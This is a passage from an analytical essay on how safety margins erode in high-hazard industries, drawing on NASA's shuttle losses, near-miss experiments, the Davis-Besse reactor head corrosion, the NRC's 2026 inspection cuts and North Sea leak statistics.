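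Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to erode them. When erosion appeared, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and kept flying. They then took further erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. They judged how much damage the shuttle could survive by how much it had already survived, so the amount they would accept grew. NASA lowered the joint's official risk rating, and in the month before Challenger's last launch it closed the problem in its reporting system.

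The foam that destroyed Columbia had a similar history. Foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on about 10 per cent of the flights for which visible evidence exists. After the foam strike on Atlantis in October 2002, managers set a deadline for a remedy that fell after the next flight, then postponed it until after the following one, Columbia's last.

The engineers' judgements make more sense given what they saw at the time. Several flights without damage often followed one with damage, so a small repair seemed to have worked. In January 1985 gas got past one O-ring after three nights of unprecedented cold, but engineers thought such cold was unlikely to return. Frequent damage came to seem routine. Meanwhile, NASA halted launches, sometimes for months, to deal with faults that could clearly lead to the loss of a shuttle. Its staff also followed the rules carefully, which Vaughan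 argues made them surer that they had done everything possible. NASA's misplaced confidence was therefore confined to flaws it had lived with for years, and an auditor who asked only whether the agency took safety seriously could have missed it.

Vaughan is cautious about blaming forgetting for the Columbia accident. NASA made many reforms after Challenger and later undid some of them. She writes that nobody can know how far laxity and forgetting were responsible, because budget decisions by the White House and Congress also undermined the reforms. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports, for example, that staff cuts reduced NASA's oversight of contractors just as it came to depend more on their engineering judgement.

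In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that precautions can weaken even when nobody misjudges a risk. He pictured daily work as movement within three limits. Beyond the first the operation loses too much money, beyond the second the staff cannot cope with the workload, and beyond the third an accident happens. Managers press for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both pressures push the work towards the safety limit. People notice expense and effort every day, but they may not find out where the safety limit lies until they cross it.

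Rasmussen thought this especially dangerous in plants with several layers of protection, where weakening one layer has no visible effect as long as the others hold. Suppose a plant has three independent barriers, each of which fails once in every 100 times it is needed. All three will fail together once in a million times. If three departments, each responsible for one barrier, let its failure rate rise fivefold to one in 20, all three barriers will fail together once in 8,000 times, making a disaster 125 times more likely.

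His remedy was to make the limits visible instead of relying on campaigns that urge people to be careful. Ken Ellis, then managing director of WANO, similarly recommended in Nuclear Engineering International that companies make the boundaries of safe work explicit and give workers chances to practise coping near them. He also warned that a good record can make people feel invulnerable, after which standards slip.

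In the same year James Reason, a British psychologist, described the process as a trade of protection for production. A company can measure its output every day, but when protection works nothing happens, and it is hard to give anyone credit for that. After an accident the company spends more on protection, then gradually moves the money and staff back to production as quiet years go by. Reason also pointed out that companies can use a safety improvement to produce more. The Davy lamp, a miner's lamp designed not to ignite gas, let British mine owners work seams they had considered too dangerous, and explosions became more frequent. Similarly, if a self-regulatory body's reviews make plants safer and its members respond by running them harder, the public may gain little.

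These theories imply different remedies. If people cut safety margins because they mistake a lack of accidents for evidence of safety, better information about the risk should help. If they cut them because of pressure from budgets and workload, they may keep doing so even when they understand the danger. The theories rest largely on studies of organisations that had already had an accident. Experiments can test whether a near miss makes people take more risks, although they cannot reproduce twenty years in a chemical plant.

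### Experiments on near misses

In this field of research, a near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that people judge such events as successes and therefore feel safer. They distinguished the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate from statistics. A near miss could lower the felt risk even if the person had a good estimate of the odds.

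In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, students ran a simulated space mission. They entered the vehicle's operations for each day and could consult estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged. The instructions set out the payoffs they could earn. All the students received the same data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Differences in the failure data therefore could not explain any extra risks that group took.

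People who had heard of a near miss chose the riskier option more often. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that near misses also made people take fewer precautions against natural disasters. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that the research on floods and hurricanes included both professional risk experts and members of the public, and that both groups took fewer precautions.

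How people interpret a near miss seems to strongly affect the risks they take afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that could have happened but did not tended to think the system was resilient and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened tended to think the system was vulnerable and took fewer. A company that reports a stuck valve as "backup system worked as designed" may therefore reassure its staff, when describing the same event as a near accident could have alarmed them.

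*Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) describes a paid experiment that gave different results. In it, 160 people watched a roulette wheel with 18 fields, one of which would cost anyone without insurance 18 units of experimental money. In a near miss, the wheel stopped on a field next to the losing one. Over 18 rounds, participants stated the prices at which they would buy or sell insurance, and one round chosen at random counted towards their real earnings.

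Near misses made no significant difference when participants stated their prices privately, or when they could see others' prices but not influence others' outcomes. When participants bid against one another in a market, buyers offered 0.26 units more for insurance after a near miss, compared with an average bid of about 2.2 across the whole experiment. So near misses, if they had any effect, made buyers more cautious. Heinrich and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier studies partly to those studies' use of hypothetical scenarios, though this description does not fit the student experiment with payoffs very well.

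The roulette experiment may not have produced complacency because the odds were so clear. Everyone could see that the chance of a loss was 1 in 18, and the wheel stopping one field away from a loss did not change it. An engineer who finds a slightly eroded O-ring does not know the odds of failure, so a safe return can change her estimate of them. Each participant also saw only about two near misses, which makes a change hard to detect. The experiment counts against the view that near misses always make people reckless, but it is weaker evidence about industries, where nobody can see the odds.

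Heinrich and colleagues cite field data, published in 1978 by Howard Kunreuther and others, suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck later let their insurance lapse. The same cause could explain the lapsed flood policies in Gallagher's data. A household might remember the last flood clearly but count every dry year since as a reason to stop paying.

### How much reassurance a quiet record justifies

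A long period without an accident is evidence that accidents are rare, so some reassurance is reasonable. Bayesian statistics, a method for combining earlier beliefs with new evidence, can show how far to lower the estimated risk.

Suppose that engineers expect one serious accident at a site every 50 years. They are not very sure of this figure, and give it the weight that they would give to a record of 50 years with one accident in it. A gamma distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about the rate of rare events, can represent this belief. If the earlier belief has the weight of *a* accidents in *b* years, and the site then has *k* accidents in *T* years, the new estimate of the yearly rate is

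$$\frac{a + k}{b + T}$$

Here *a* is 1 and *b* is 50. After 25 years without an accident, the estimate is

$$\frac{1 + 0}{50 + 25} = \frac{1}{75}$$

The expected rate has fallen by a third, from one accident in 50 years to one in 75. A single accident in the following year would more than reverse this, raising the estimate to 2 ÷ 76, or one in 38 years.

How far the estimate falls depends on how firmly the engineers held it at first. If it had rested on the equivalent of 200 years with four accidents, 25 quiet years would reduce it only from one in 50 to about one in 56. If it had rested on half an accident in 25 years, the same quiet years would halve it to one in 100. People with different knowledge can therefore reasonably find the same record more or less reassuring, but none of them would be justified in concluding that an accident cannot happen.

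However, this calculation applies only to the site as its staff ran it during those years, with the precautions in force, and provides little evidence about the risk without them. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* compares the mistake of dropping precautions because no accident has happened to that of a man who snaps his fingers to keep elephants away and concludes from their absence that he can stop. Most people have never had a serious accident, so their own experience suggests that the precautions are unnecessary.

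Suppose the engineers know from tests that their precautions make accidents ten times less likely. After the 25 quiet years, they expect one accident in 75 years with the precautions, and so one in 7.5 years without them. If they relax the precautions so that accidents are only five times less likely, the expected rate doubles to one in 37.5 years, which is worse than the one in 50 years they started with. If one in 50 years had been an acceptable risk, the quiet record would justify some relaxation, but much less than a manager might assume.

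Drift makes an accident-free record even more misleading. If the true annual risk starts at one in 50 and staff cut corners so gradually that it rises by 5 per cent a year, it will be about one in 15 by the 26th year. There would still be a 38 per cent chance of no accident in the first 25 years, compared with 61 per cent if the risk had stayed constant. The simple formula would then put the risk at one in 75, too low by a factor of five. The formula assumes a constant risk, so it doesn't account for drift.

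### Whether complacency is only a label

Critics object that "complacency" explains nothing, because investigators apply it only after an accident. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has argued that the reasoning is circular. Investigators say that a crew missed a warning because it was complacent, then cite the missed warning as evidence of complacency. Hindsight makes this mistake easy, because once investigators know which valve failed, they can find every occasion on which someone decided not to repair it, without examining similar decisions about valves that didn't fail.

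The same problem affects claims about near misses. Tinsley has written that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. This may well be true, but it is little help in judging how dangerous it is to ignore a near miss, because the count leaves out organisations that ignored one and never had a disaster.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied people supervising automated equipment, made the objection more precise. An operator with many gauges to watch should seldom look at one that hardly ever shows a fault, so she will miss some faults even if she divides her attention as well as possible. They argued that to prove complacency, a researcher must work out how often she should check the gauge and show that she checked it less often.

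Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, compared flying the shuttle with known faults to playing Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that this comparison was possible only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows he may be about to die. NASA's staff had judged one launch at a time, and each decision had seemed correct to them.

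Complacency can still be tested, even though this objection is strong against many accident reports. Researchers could use Moray and Inagaki's own standard, which compares how much people check with how much checking is justified. This comparison closely matches the definition of complacency as confidence beyond the evidence. Researchers would have to take the measurements before an accident and apply the same ones to organisations that never have one.

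Several signs of complacency are visible before an accident. The US Department of Energy's *Briefing Notes* (2003), which summarise a talk by the writer James Chiles, list unanswered warning memos and deferred maintenance among the features that the Columbia accident shared with most industrial accidents. The notes cite deferred maintenance as a primary cause of the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. NASA twice postponed the foam repair, and anyone could have recorded each postponement on the day it happened. WANO's (2003) warning about overconfidence at plants with ten or more good years was a prediction that later events could support or contradict.

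But Chiles drew his list from accidents, so Dekker's objection applies to it too. To test the theory fairly, researchers could count overdue repairs and unanswered warnings at every plant in an industry each year. They could then check whether the counts rose with the years since a plant's last serious event, and whether plants with higher counts later had more precursors. If neither were true, there would be good reason to doubt the theory.

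BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes Madsen's study of anomalies from two decades of unmanned NASA flights. The study found that near misses were less likely to be reported when the agency's safety climate was poor, and that reporting improved when NASA emphasised safety over other goals. Researchers can therefore study attention to safety without waiting for a disaster, but this result does not show that quiet years caused the attention to lapse.

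Measuring beforehand can also give the wrong answer, as it did on the Deepwater Horizon, which reviewers rated "relatively strong" five weeks before the blowout. A growing backlog of repairs would be evidence of drift, but not necessarily of complacency, because managers may postpone work they know is urgent when they have no money for it. To find out whether complacency was the cause, researchers would also need to ask managers each year how likely they thought a serious accident was. If the managers' estimates fell by much more than the record justified as the backlog grew, complacency would be a good explanation. The pressures Rasmussen described would be a better one if the estimates stayed the same.

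## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators have reviewed one another's plants through INPO for more than 45 years. Most measures of the plants' performance have improved since 2000, and in 2026 the NRC cited the improvement when it decided to inspect them less. This suggests that the reviews don't depend only on the memory of Three Mile Island, because otherwise they should have weakened long ago. The main evidence against this comes from one plant in Ohio, which had an excellent reputation until workers found a hole in the top of its reactor in 2002.

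### The record of the whole fleet

In the early 1980s the average American reactor produced about 60 per cent of the electricity it could have produced by running at full power all year. By 2003 it produced about 90 per cent, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A neglected plant breaks down often, so this rise is evidence against a general decline in maintenance. But the figure, known as the capacity factor, measures output rather than safety. Companies earn money by keeping reactors running, so they would have wanted a higher figure even if Three Mile Island had never happened. They can also raise it for a few years by putting off repairs.

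Counts of problems are better evidence. King (2026) presented 25 years of them to the NRC's commissioners in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. King, the agency's executive director for operations, was asking the commissioners to approve fewer inspections, and his staff had looked for trends that might justify this.

The yearly number of precursors fell by about 60 per cent between 2000 and 2024. This is the most trustworthy of the trends, because the NRC's criteria for counting an event as a precursor changed little in that time. Since 2020 reactors have had about half as many unplanned shutdowns a year as they had from 2000 to 2004, despite a slight recent rise. Inspection findings more serious than "green", the NRC's grade for very low safety significance, have averaged about 70 per cent fewer a year since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014.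 Thirteen reactors closed over the period and four started or restarted, but the trends look much the same when NRC staff calculate them per reactor.

King's staff cautioned that part of the fall in serious findings came from changed thresholds for security violations, and much of it from plant modifications that made any given equipment failure less dangerous. Suppose a crew in 2005 and another in 2020 each left the same pump out of service by mistake. If the later plant had a spare pump, the NRC would grade its crew's mistake as less serious because the spare kept the public safer, even though both crews had been equally careless.

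Minor findings reveal more about daily conduct, but their trend is less clear. Findings that came to light through harm to equipment or operations fell by 25 to 50 per cent over 20 years, depending on the years compared. Findings that inspectors made themselves fell much more steeply from 2015 to 2020, then rose again until 2024. Much of this swing came from changes in the inspectors' work. In 2015 the NRC trained them to apply the threshold for recording a finding more uniformly, and in 2020 the pandemic disrupted their visits. The NRC gave the training only once, and King adds that its effect diminishes as inspectors leave. Regulators, like companies, can evidently lose organisational memory through staff turnover.

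All these data begin in 2000, 21 years after Three Mile Island. If the extra effort that depended on memory of the accident halved every five years, only about 5 per cent of it would have been left by then, and the NRC's figures would miss almost all of the decline. If it halved every 20 years, 48 per cent would have been left in 2000 and 21 per cent in 2024. That loss should appear in the figures unless something else, such as the modifications to the plants, outweighed it. The record is therefore good evidence that American plants have not generally become more dangerous since 2000, but much weaker evidence that memory has not faded.

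National figures can also hide a bad plant. If one of the country's 95 or so reactors tripled its usual number of precursors while the others stayed the same, the national total would rise by only about 2 per cent. A precursor also enters the count only after somebody finds it, which took years at Davis-Besse.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant at Oak Harbor, Ohio, was on the NRC's list of troubled plants in the mid-1980s. It then recovered and regularly ranked among the country's top ten or fifteen plants, and other plants measured themselves against it. In 2001 its load factor was 99.7 per cent, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

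The reactor is a steel vessel whose bolted lid, called the head, is 6.63 inches thick. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the head and house the machinery that moves the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When a nozzle cracks, water can leak out and turn to steam, leaving the acid on the head. Under some conditions, the acid corrodes the steel.

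On 5 March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped to one side, although more than six inches of solid steel should have held it in place. Next to the nozzle they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went all the way through the steel, as NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which was not designed for the purpose, had held back the cooling water, at a pressure of about 2,150 pounds per square inch. The lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit for Congress.

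If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost its cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. At a hearing transcribed in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), Senator George Voinovich of Ohio cast doubt on those systems, quoting a company engineer as saying that the emergency cooling "would not have worked as it's designed to work". There was no accident, but GAO called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

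The signs had been visible for about six years. The plant's operator, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), held more than 120 interviews to find out why its staff had not recognised them. The main entries in the table come from the timeline in FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002).

| Year | What the staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Mounds of boric acid on the reactor head | Wrote a report, later lowered its priority, and closed it after 2 years and 9 months |
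| 1998 | An uneven layer over most of the head, with fist-sized lumps | Cleaned only part of it |
| 1999 | Rust in the air filters of the containment building | Blamed other equipment and installed extra filters to remove the rust |
| 2000 | Large deposits that had flowed like lava through openings around the head | Restarted the reactor and ran it for almost two more years |
| 2001 | Boric acid building up in the radiation monitors | Moved the sampling point to reduce the build-up |

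In November 1999 an independent laboratory concluded that the particles in the filters probably came from a steam leak. By then the staff were frequently cleaning the containment building's air coolers, which had rarely needed it in earlier years. They cleaned them 18 times in 1999 alone. These measures kept the plant running and made the evidence less disruptive. The sequence closely resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan traced at NASA.

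The engineers had some reason to think the deposits were harmless, because dry boric acid corrodes steel very slowly. But tests of leaking nozzles had shown that the wet acid could remove about four inches of steel a year. At that rate it would eat through the head in about 20 months, less than the time between the shutdowns of 2000 and 2002. Some people at the NRC knew of these tests, but most of its staff did not appreciate the results.

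The general danger was also well known. A French plant found cracked nozzles in 1991. In 1993 American reactor owners considered whether a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, and concluded that inspections would reveal the acid long before it did serious damage. The NRC agreed. People at Davis-Besse saw the acid but never cleaned the head thoroughly enough to look at the metal underneath.

In 2001 operators found dangerous cracks in the nozzles at Oconee, a plant of similar design. The NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FENOC wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff prepared an order to close FENOC's plant, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. GAO found that the agency had underestimated the risk of waiting, and that even its own estimate exceeded the level it normally accepted. FENOC itself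 discovered the cavity during an inspection that the NRC had insisted on and the company had tried to postpone.

FENOC dated the decline at the plant to the mid-1990s, when managers began to focus on production and to treat minimum compliance with regulations as safe enough. Senior managers' bonuses rewarded production more than safety. Staff assumed a problem was not serious until someone proved it was. The company also concluded that its programmes for controlling boric acid would have prevented the serious damage if people had followed them. So the written rules were adequate, and the main weakening was in conduct. Nuclear Engineering International reports that when the company explained that its staff had expected nozzle cracking to appear at other plants first, the NRC called this a state of "complete denial".

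The NRC also inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered the owner a good performer, according to GAO. The agency's regional managers were preoccupied with plants they thought were worse. Its senior inspector at the site learned of the deposits in the spring of 2000 but neither followed up on them nor told his supervisor.

### What INPO knew

INPO evaluates every American plant, so its reviewers almost certainly visited Davis-Besse during the six years when the signs were visible. Because INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers missed the signs or reported them and failed to persuade the managers.

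In the early 1990s, the watchdog group Public Citizen compared secret INPO reports with the NRC's public ones. INPO had recorded a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. The NRC replied in 1994 that its assessment of Davis-Besse and INPO's were "in substantial agreement". If the two still agreed a few years later, when the plant's reactor was corroding, INPO probably thought well of the plant too.

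The system built after Three Mile Island did succeed in getting companies to share technical warnings by the 1990s. Before 1979, they had not warned one another about the faulty type of relief valve. FENOC judged that warnings had reached Davis-Besse through an adequate process and that the plant's staff had failed to apply them. The NRC's task force concluded that the industry as a whole and the NRC had also failed to follow up what they knew about leaks.

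After the discovery, INPO sent the utilities a confidential report, which someone leaked to the New York Times late in 2002. Its main warning, as Schaefer describes it in *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*, was that the company had put production ahead of safety and that other companies might be doing the same. INPO's spokesman would not discuss the report, but he said that human failings had caused a growing share of plant problems in recent years. INPO deserves some credit for giving its members such an unwelcome warning, but it did so after the damage had occurred, and the public learned of it only through the leak.

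The cost of the long shutdown at Davis-Besse gave other operators a strong reason to pay attention, whatever they remembered of 1979. By December 2002 the plant's owner had spent more than $400 million on repairs and replacement electricity, according to Ideastream (2002), and the plant stayed shut until March 2004. The NRC's fine was much smaller, at more than $5 million, according to NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. The risk of such costs had not protected Davis-Besse itself, presumably because its managers did not expect a shutdown.

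Fading memory of Three Mile Island cannot by itself explain why one plant declined so much further than the rest. The decline began about fifteen years after the accident, which is a plausible delay, but just as much time had passed at every other American plant. According to Nuclear Engineering International, those plants reported much better results when the NRC asked about their reactor heads. Duke Power, for example, had kept up with the French discoveries and dealt with its own cracked nozzles well.

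Local causes explain the difference better. Davis-Besse had a long run of success and managers who rewarded production. Commercial pressure was also growing throughout the industry. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a critical report from a government watchdog group, quotes an April 1996 warning from Shirley Ann Jackson, then chair of the NRC. She feared that competition in the electricity market might push companies to cut spending until safety suffered. But Hausman found that restructured markets made nuclear plants safer, which suggests that most companies coped with the pressure.

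The effect of the plant's own scare may also have faded. In 2009 the NRC was satisfied that the owner had corrected the organisational problems behind the corrosion. The Toledo Blade (2021) reported that a special NRC inspection in 2021 examined five recent failures of emergency diesel generators and an unplanned shutdown with several complications. The NRC maintained that the public had not been in danger, but Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called the inspectors' report "deeply disturbing". Twelve years is long enough for organisational problems to return, but ageing equipment could have caused the failures instead.

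### Complacency at WANO's Berlin meeting

When WANO's members met in Berlin in 2003, the chairman of its Paris centre listed eight recent incidents in six countries, including Davis-Besse, falsified data at TEPCO in Japan and damaged fuel at the Paks plant in Hungary. According to Nuclear Engineering International, WANO's managing director, Sig Berg, then said that in events of this kind managers had accepted faulty equipment for years, felt pressure to keep producing and failed to criticise themselves. Berg thought the "most deadly" common feature was a belief that a plant was performing well when it no longer was.

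A manager from Germany's Philippsburg plant, which had run with too little boron in its water, blamed 17 years of successful operation for the error. He said his staff had lost touch with how other plants worked, stopped asking why a valve was open or closed, and learned nothing from trouble with the same valve in 2000. Robert Saunders, president of FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), told the meeting that his managers and employees had become arrogant and complacent.

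Paks is harder to fit into this account because its managers had been conscientious members of WANO and had not cut themselves off from other operators as the staff at Davis-Besse and Philippsburg had. In April 2003, fuel at the plant was seriously damaged while being cleaned in equipment that a contractor had designed badly. The chairman of WANO's Moscow centre concluded that safety culture had been inadequate throughout the organisation. Despite the plant's active membership, the problem had evidently not become clear enough beforehand for anyone to correct it.

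Berg's study began with plants that had been in trouble, so Dekker's objection about hindsight applies to it. The objection applies less to the British case, because WANO's reviewers recorded the weaknesses as they found them. In July 2001 they examined British Energy, which supplied a fifth of the country's electricity, and found that "just about everything" needed improvement. When they returned in June 2003, they found progress "unacceptably slow". WANO had no power to make the company fix the problems. British Energy was also close to insolvency, which may explain the delay better than a lack of concern would.

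The meeting is some evidence against a general loss of will. Senior managers described their own failures in detail to their competitors, with journalists there to report it. An industry that had stopped caring about accidents would be unlikely to do this.

### Fukushima

TEPCO appeared on WANO's list of troubled operators eight years before its Fukushima plant melted down in March 2011. Nilsen reports in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* that Japanese courts later blamed a culture of collusion between the company and the government. When independent inspectors found safety problems at the plant, regulators in effect left it to police itself. Fukushima is therefore a warning about self-regulation without a strong regulator. It is a poor test of whether self-regulation weakens as memories of disaster fade, because Japan's industry had apparently never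 learned the lessons of the earlier accidents.

Japanese operators founded the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute in 2012, after the Fukushima accident, to review plants much as INPO does. The institute is now about as old as INPO was in 1993, and many of its members' reactors stood idle for years after the accident, so its operating record is too short to show whether its standards have held.

After Fukushima, American operators added backup equipment, which *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* partly credits for the lower risk at American plants today. They have therefore not had 45 uninterrupted years to forget Three Mile Island. Chernobyl came seven years after it, Davis-Besse sixteen years after Chernobyl, and Fukushima nine years after Davis-Besse. If each of these renewed the industry's concern, as a new flood renews demand for insurance, the longest gap between reminders was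 the sixteen years that ended with Davis-Besse. This suggests that 45 years without a reminder could have gone worse, though one case cannot establish a pattern.

### The inspection cuts of 2026

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved most of King's proposals. Together with changes made in 2025, the decision reduces baseline inspections, which every plant receives regardless of its record, by an estimated 38 per cent. These inspections had taken 2,012 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site, so a cut of that size would leave about 1,250. The NRC (2026) cited "sustained industry performance" among its reasons. Each plant will keep at least two resident inspectors.

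*Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records the commissioners' instructions, which make some inspections much less frequent. A team of engineers will examine each plant every three years instead of every year. The team that checks how well a company finds and corrects its own problems will also come every three years, with two fewer members. Davis-Besse failed in this area when its staff recorded the deposits and then closed the reports without finding the cause.

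On 3 April the commissioners approved a similar cut to security inspections, which will now use about half as many resources, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). The plants will also contribute more to planning the mock attacks that test their defences, though the NRC will still review and approve the scenarios.

The case for the cuts is that the plants now perform well enough to need less inspection. Weaver pointed out that inspection hours had hardly changed since 2000, while precursors, shutdowns and serious findings had all become rarer. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told staff that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning took a lot of time and found little, because most companies now managed these things well. Older evidence supports him to some extent. A government audit quoted by POGO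 found that the operators, not the NRC, had first identified all 16 significant events of 1993.

The NRC's staff pointed to fewer accident precursors and to physical changes in the plants, which are better reasons for the cuts than a long run without accidents. The cuts could therefore count as justified relaxation rather than erosion. However, before King's staff finished their analysis, Congress had told the agency to reduce the burden on companies in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, and President Trump had done the same in an executive order of May 2025. The evidence may be sound, but it was not the only reason the agency looked for reductions.

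Allison MacFarlane, a former chair of the NRC, compared the American situation with Japan's before Fukushima. Shortly before the March vote, she told Nilsen that the United States no longer had an independent regulator. Lyman agreed that the president's orders had "essentially broken" the agency's independence and given much of its authority to the industry. The White House budget office can now review reactor safety rules, and many NRC staff have taken early retirement. An NRC employee, speaking anonymously, did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident, but thought that some problems would go unnoticed. The employee said that inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed.

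The strongest reason for concern is that operators achieved their good record while the NRC was inspecting them for about 2,000 hours a year, so it is not evidence of how they would behave with 1,250. If companies maintain their plants well because it is profitable, the loss of inspections may make little difference. If some do so because an inspector might look, maintenance could slip, especially in places that do not affect output, such as the surface of a reactor head. The NRC has made this mistake before, on a smaller scale, when it relaxed its scrutiny of Davis-Besse because the plant had performed well.

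The commissioners allowed staff to increase inspections again if safety performance declines significantly, and required them to assess the combined effect of the changes, with a target date of December 2028. But fewer inspections will make a decline harder to detect. Acid that corrodes as fast as the worst in the tests could eat through a reactor head between two of the new three-yearly inspections. The NRC has required more thorough examinations of reactor heads since 2002, so this fault is now less likely to be missed, but other faults might not have their own examination.

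If the NRC inspects plants less often, the public will depend more on INPO's reviews, which it cannot read. The commissioners told their staff to consider whether the NRC's agreement with INPO needs updating, but only after the 2028 assessment, so this greater dependence will last at least two years.

The cuts can be explained without forgetting. In February 2003, less than a year after the discovery at Davis-Besse, Voinovich objected to a White House proposal to spend less on inspections. He certainly remembered the corrosion, and the officials who wrote the budget probably did too. Complaints about lax oversight also predate Davis-Besse. POGO quotes an NRC official who wrote in 1987, eight years after Three Mile Island, that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If he was right, some of the weakness that critics see today may have been there almost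 from the beginning.

### Which kinds of erosion the record supports

INPO itself still exists and still reviews every plant, but outsiders cannot judge whether its standards have softened.

Changes to the government's rules are easier to track. The NRC's new threshold for recording a finding modestly softens the written rules. Public reports will include fewer minor findings, but companies must still correct every violation that inspectors discover. The industry influenced the rules long before the recent changes. ProPublica reported in 2011 that the NRC's guides on how to follow its rules relied heavily on material written by the industry's trade group. At that time, the agency was also taking about 120 significant enforcement actions a year.

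External enforcement has weakened since 2025 by any measure of inspectors' time. This counts as erosion only if the danger has not fallen enough to justify the change. Precursors fell by 60 per cent and inspection hours by 38 per cent, but the two percentages are not comparable because nobody knows how many precursors an hour of inspection prevents. King conceded that he could not calculate exactly how many hours are needed from his data.

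Daily conduct clearly declined at Davis-Besse, where staff stopped following adequate procedures years before anyone found the cavity, but there is no good evidence of a decline across the country. The risk of an accident has probably fallen since 2000, partly because of better equipment, which could also be hiding some carelessness. Precursors and unplanned shutdowns will be the most useful figures for detecting any future decline in conduct, because the new threshold does not apply to them. A fall in minor findings after 2026 will be very weak evidence that conduct has improved.

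## Offshore drilling after Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon

After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain required operators to convince a government regulator that their installations were safe. After Deepwater Horizon, the United States tightened its rules, and the industry set up a voluntary safety body that some of the weakest companies never joined. Serious oil and gas leaks in British waters became much rarer between 2010 and 2025, more than twenty years after Piper Alpha, whereas fading memory alone would have made them more common. The American body's main weaknesses seem to have been there from the start.

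### Piper Alpha and the safety case

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, north-east of Aberdeen. On 6 July 1988 the night crew started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate leaked and exploded, and the disaster killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a public inquiry that reported in 1990. The government accepted all his recommendations and moved responsibility for regulating offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

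Cullen's main proposal was the safety case, a document in which a company that wants to run an installation must describe in detail how it will identify and manage the hazards. The regulator reviews the document before work begins and later inspects the installation against it, according to the National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023). The company has to explain why a particular valve is enough, for example, and not just show that the platform has it, as a conventional rulebook might require.

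A company that has forgotten Piper Alpha still can't operate in British waters without a safety case. The requirement is therefore part of the lasting support, written *s(t)* earlier. That support can still decay, because a company can copy its old safety case without rethinking it and a busy regulator can approve the copy.

### Oil and gas leaks in the North Sea

Piper Alpha began with a leak, so leaks are useful precursors to count. British figures grade them as major, significant or minor according to their potential to cause a major accident if they ignited, as OEUK's *Hydrocarbon Releases Statistics* explains. (OEUK, or Offshore Energies UK, is the industry's trade body.)

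There were 85 significant leaks in 2009–10 and 73 the year after, according to Envirotech Online's *Threat to water quality from oil and gas leaks falls*. In 2025 there were 19 significant leaks and no major ones, according to OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026). Part of this fall must be due to the industry shrinking, since British production has been declining since 2000. But even if activity had halved, an unchanged leak rate would have produced about 42 significant leaks in 2025, more than twice the actual number.

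The first part of the fall coincided with Deepwater Horizon. Steve Walker, HSE's head of offshore safety, credited an industry programme called Step Change and said the Gulf disaster should remain "a stark reminder of what can go wrong offshore". The disaster may have renewed concern in Britain, as Chernobyl may have among American nuclear operators. But a drop of 12 in one year is weak evidence of this, because the count would typically change by about as much by chance alone.

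The table shows more recent years, using OEUK's *Hydrocarbon Releases* (2019) and *Quarterly HCR Stats 2024 Q4* (2025), along with the 2025 figures. The third column leaves out leaks that only European rules required companies to report.

| Year | All leaks | Reportable under Britain's own rules | Significant or major |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 112 | 99 | at least 22 |
| 2023 | 85 | 62 | 21 |
| 2024 | 92 | 62 | 27 |
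| 2025 | 67 | 56 | 19 |

The last figure for 2018 is a minimum because 63 of that year's leaks did not yet have a grade.

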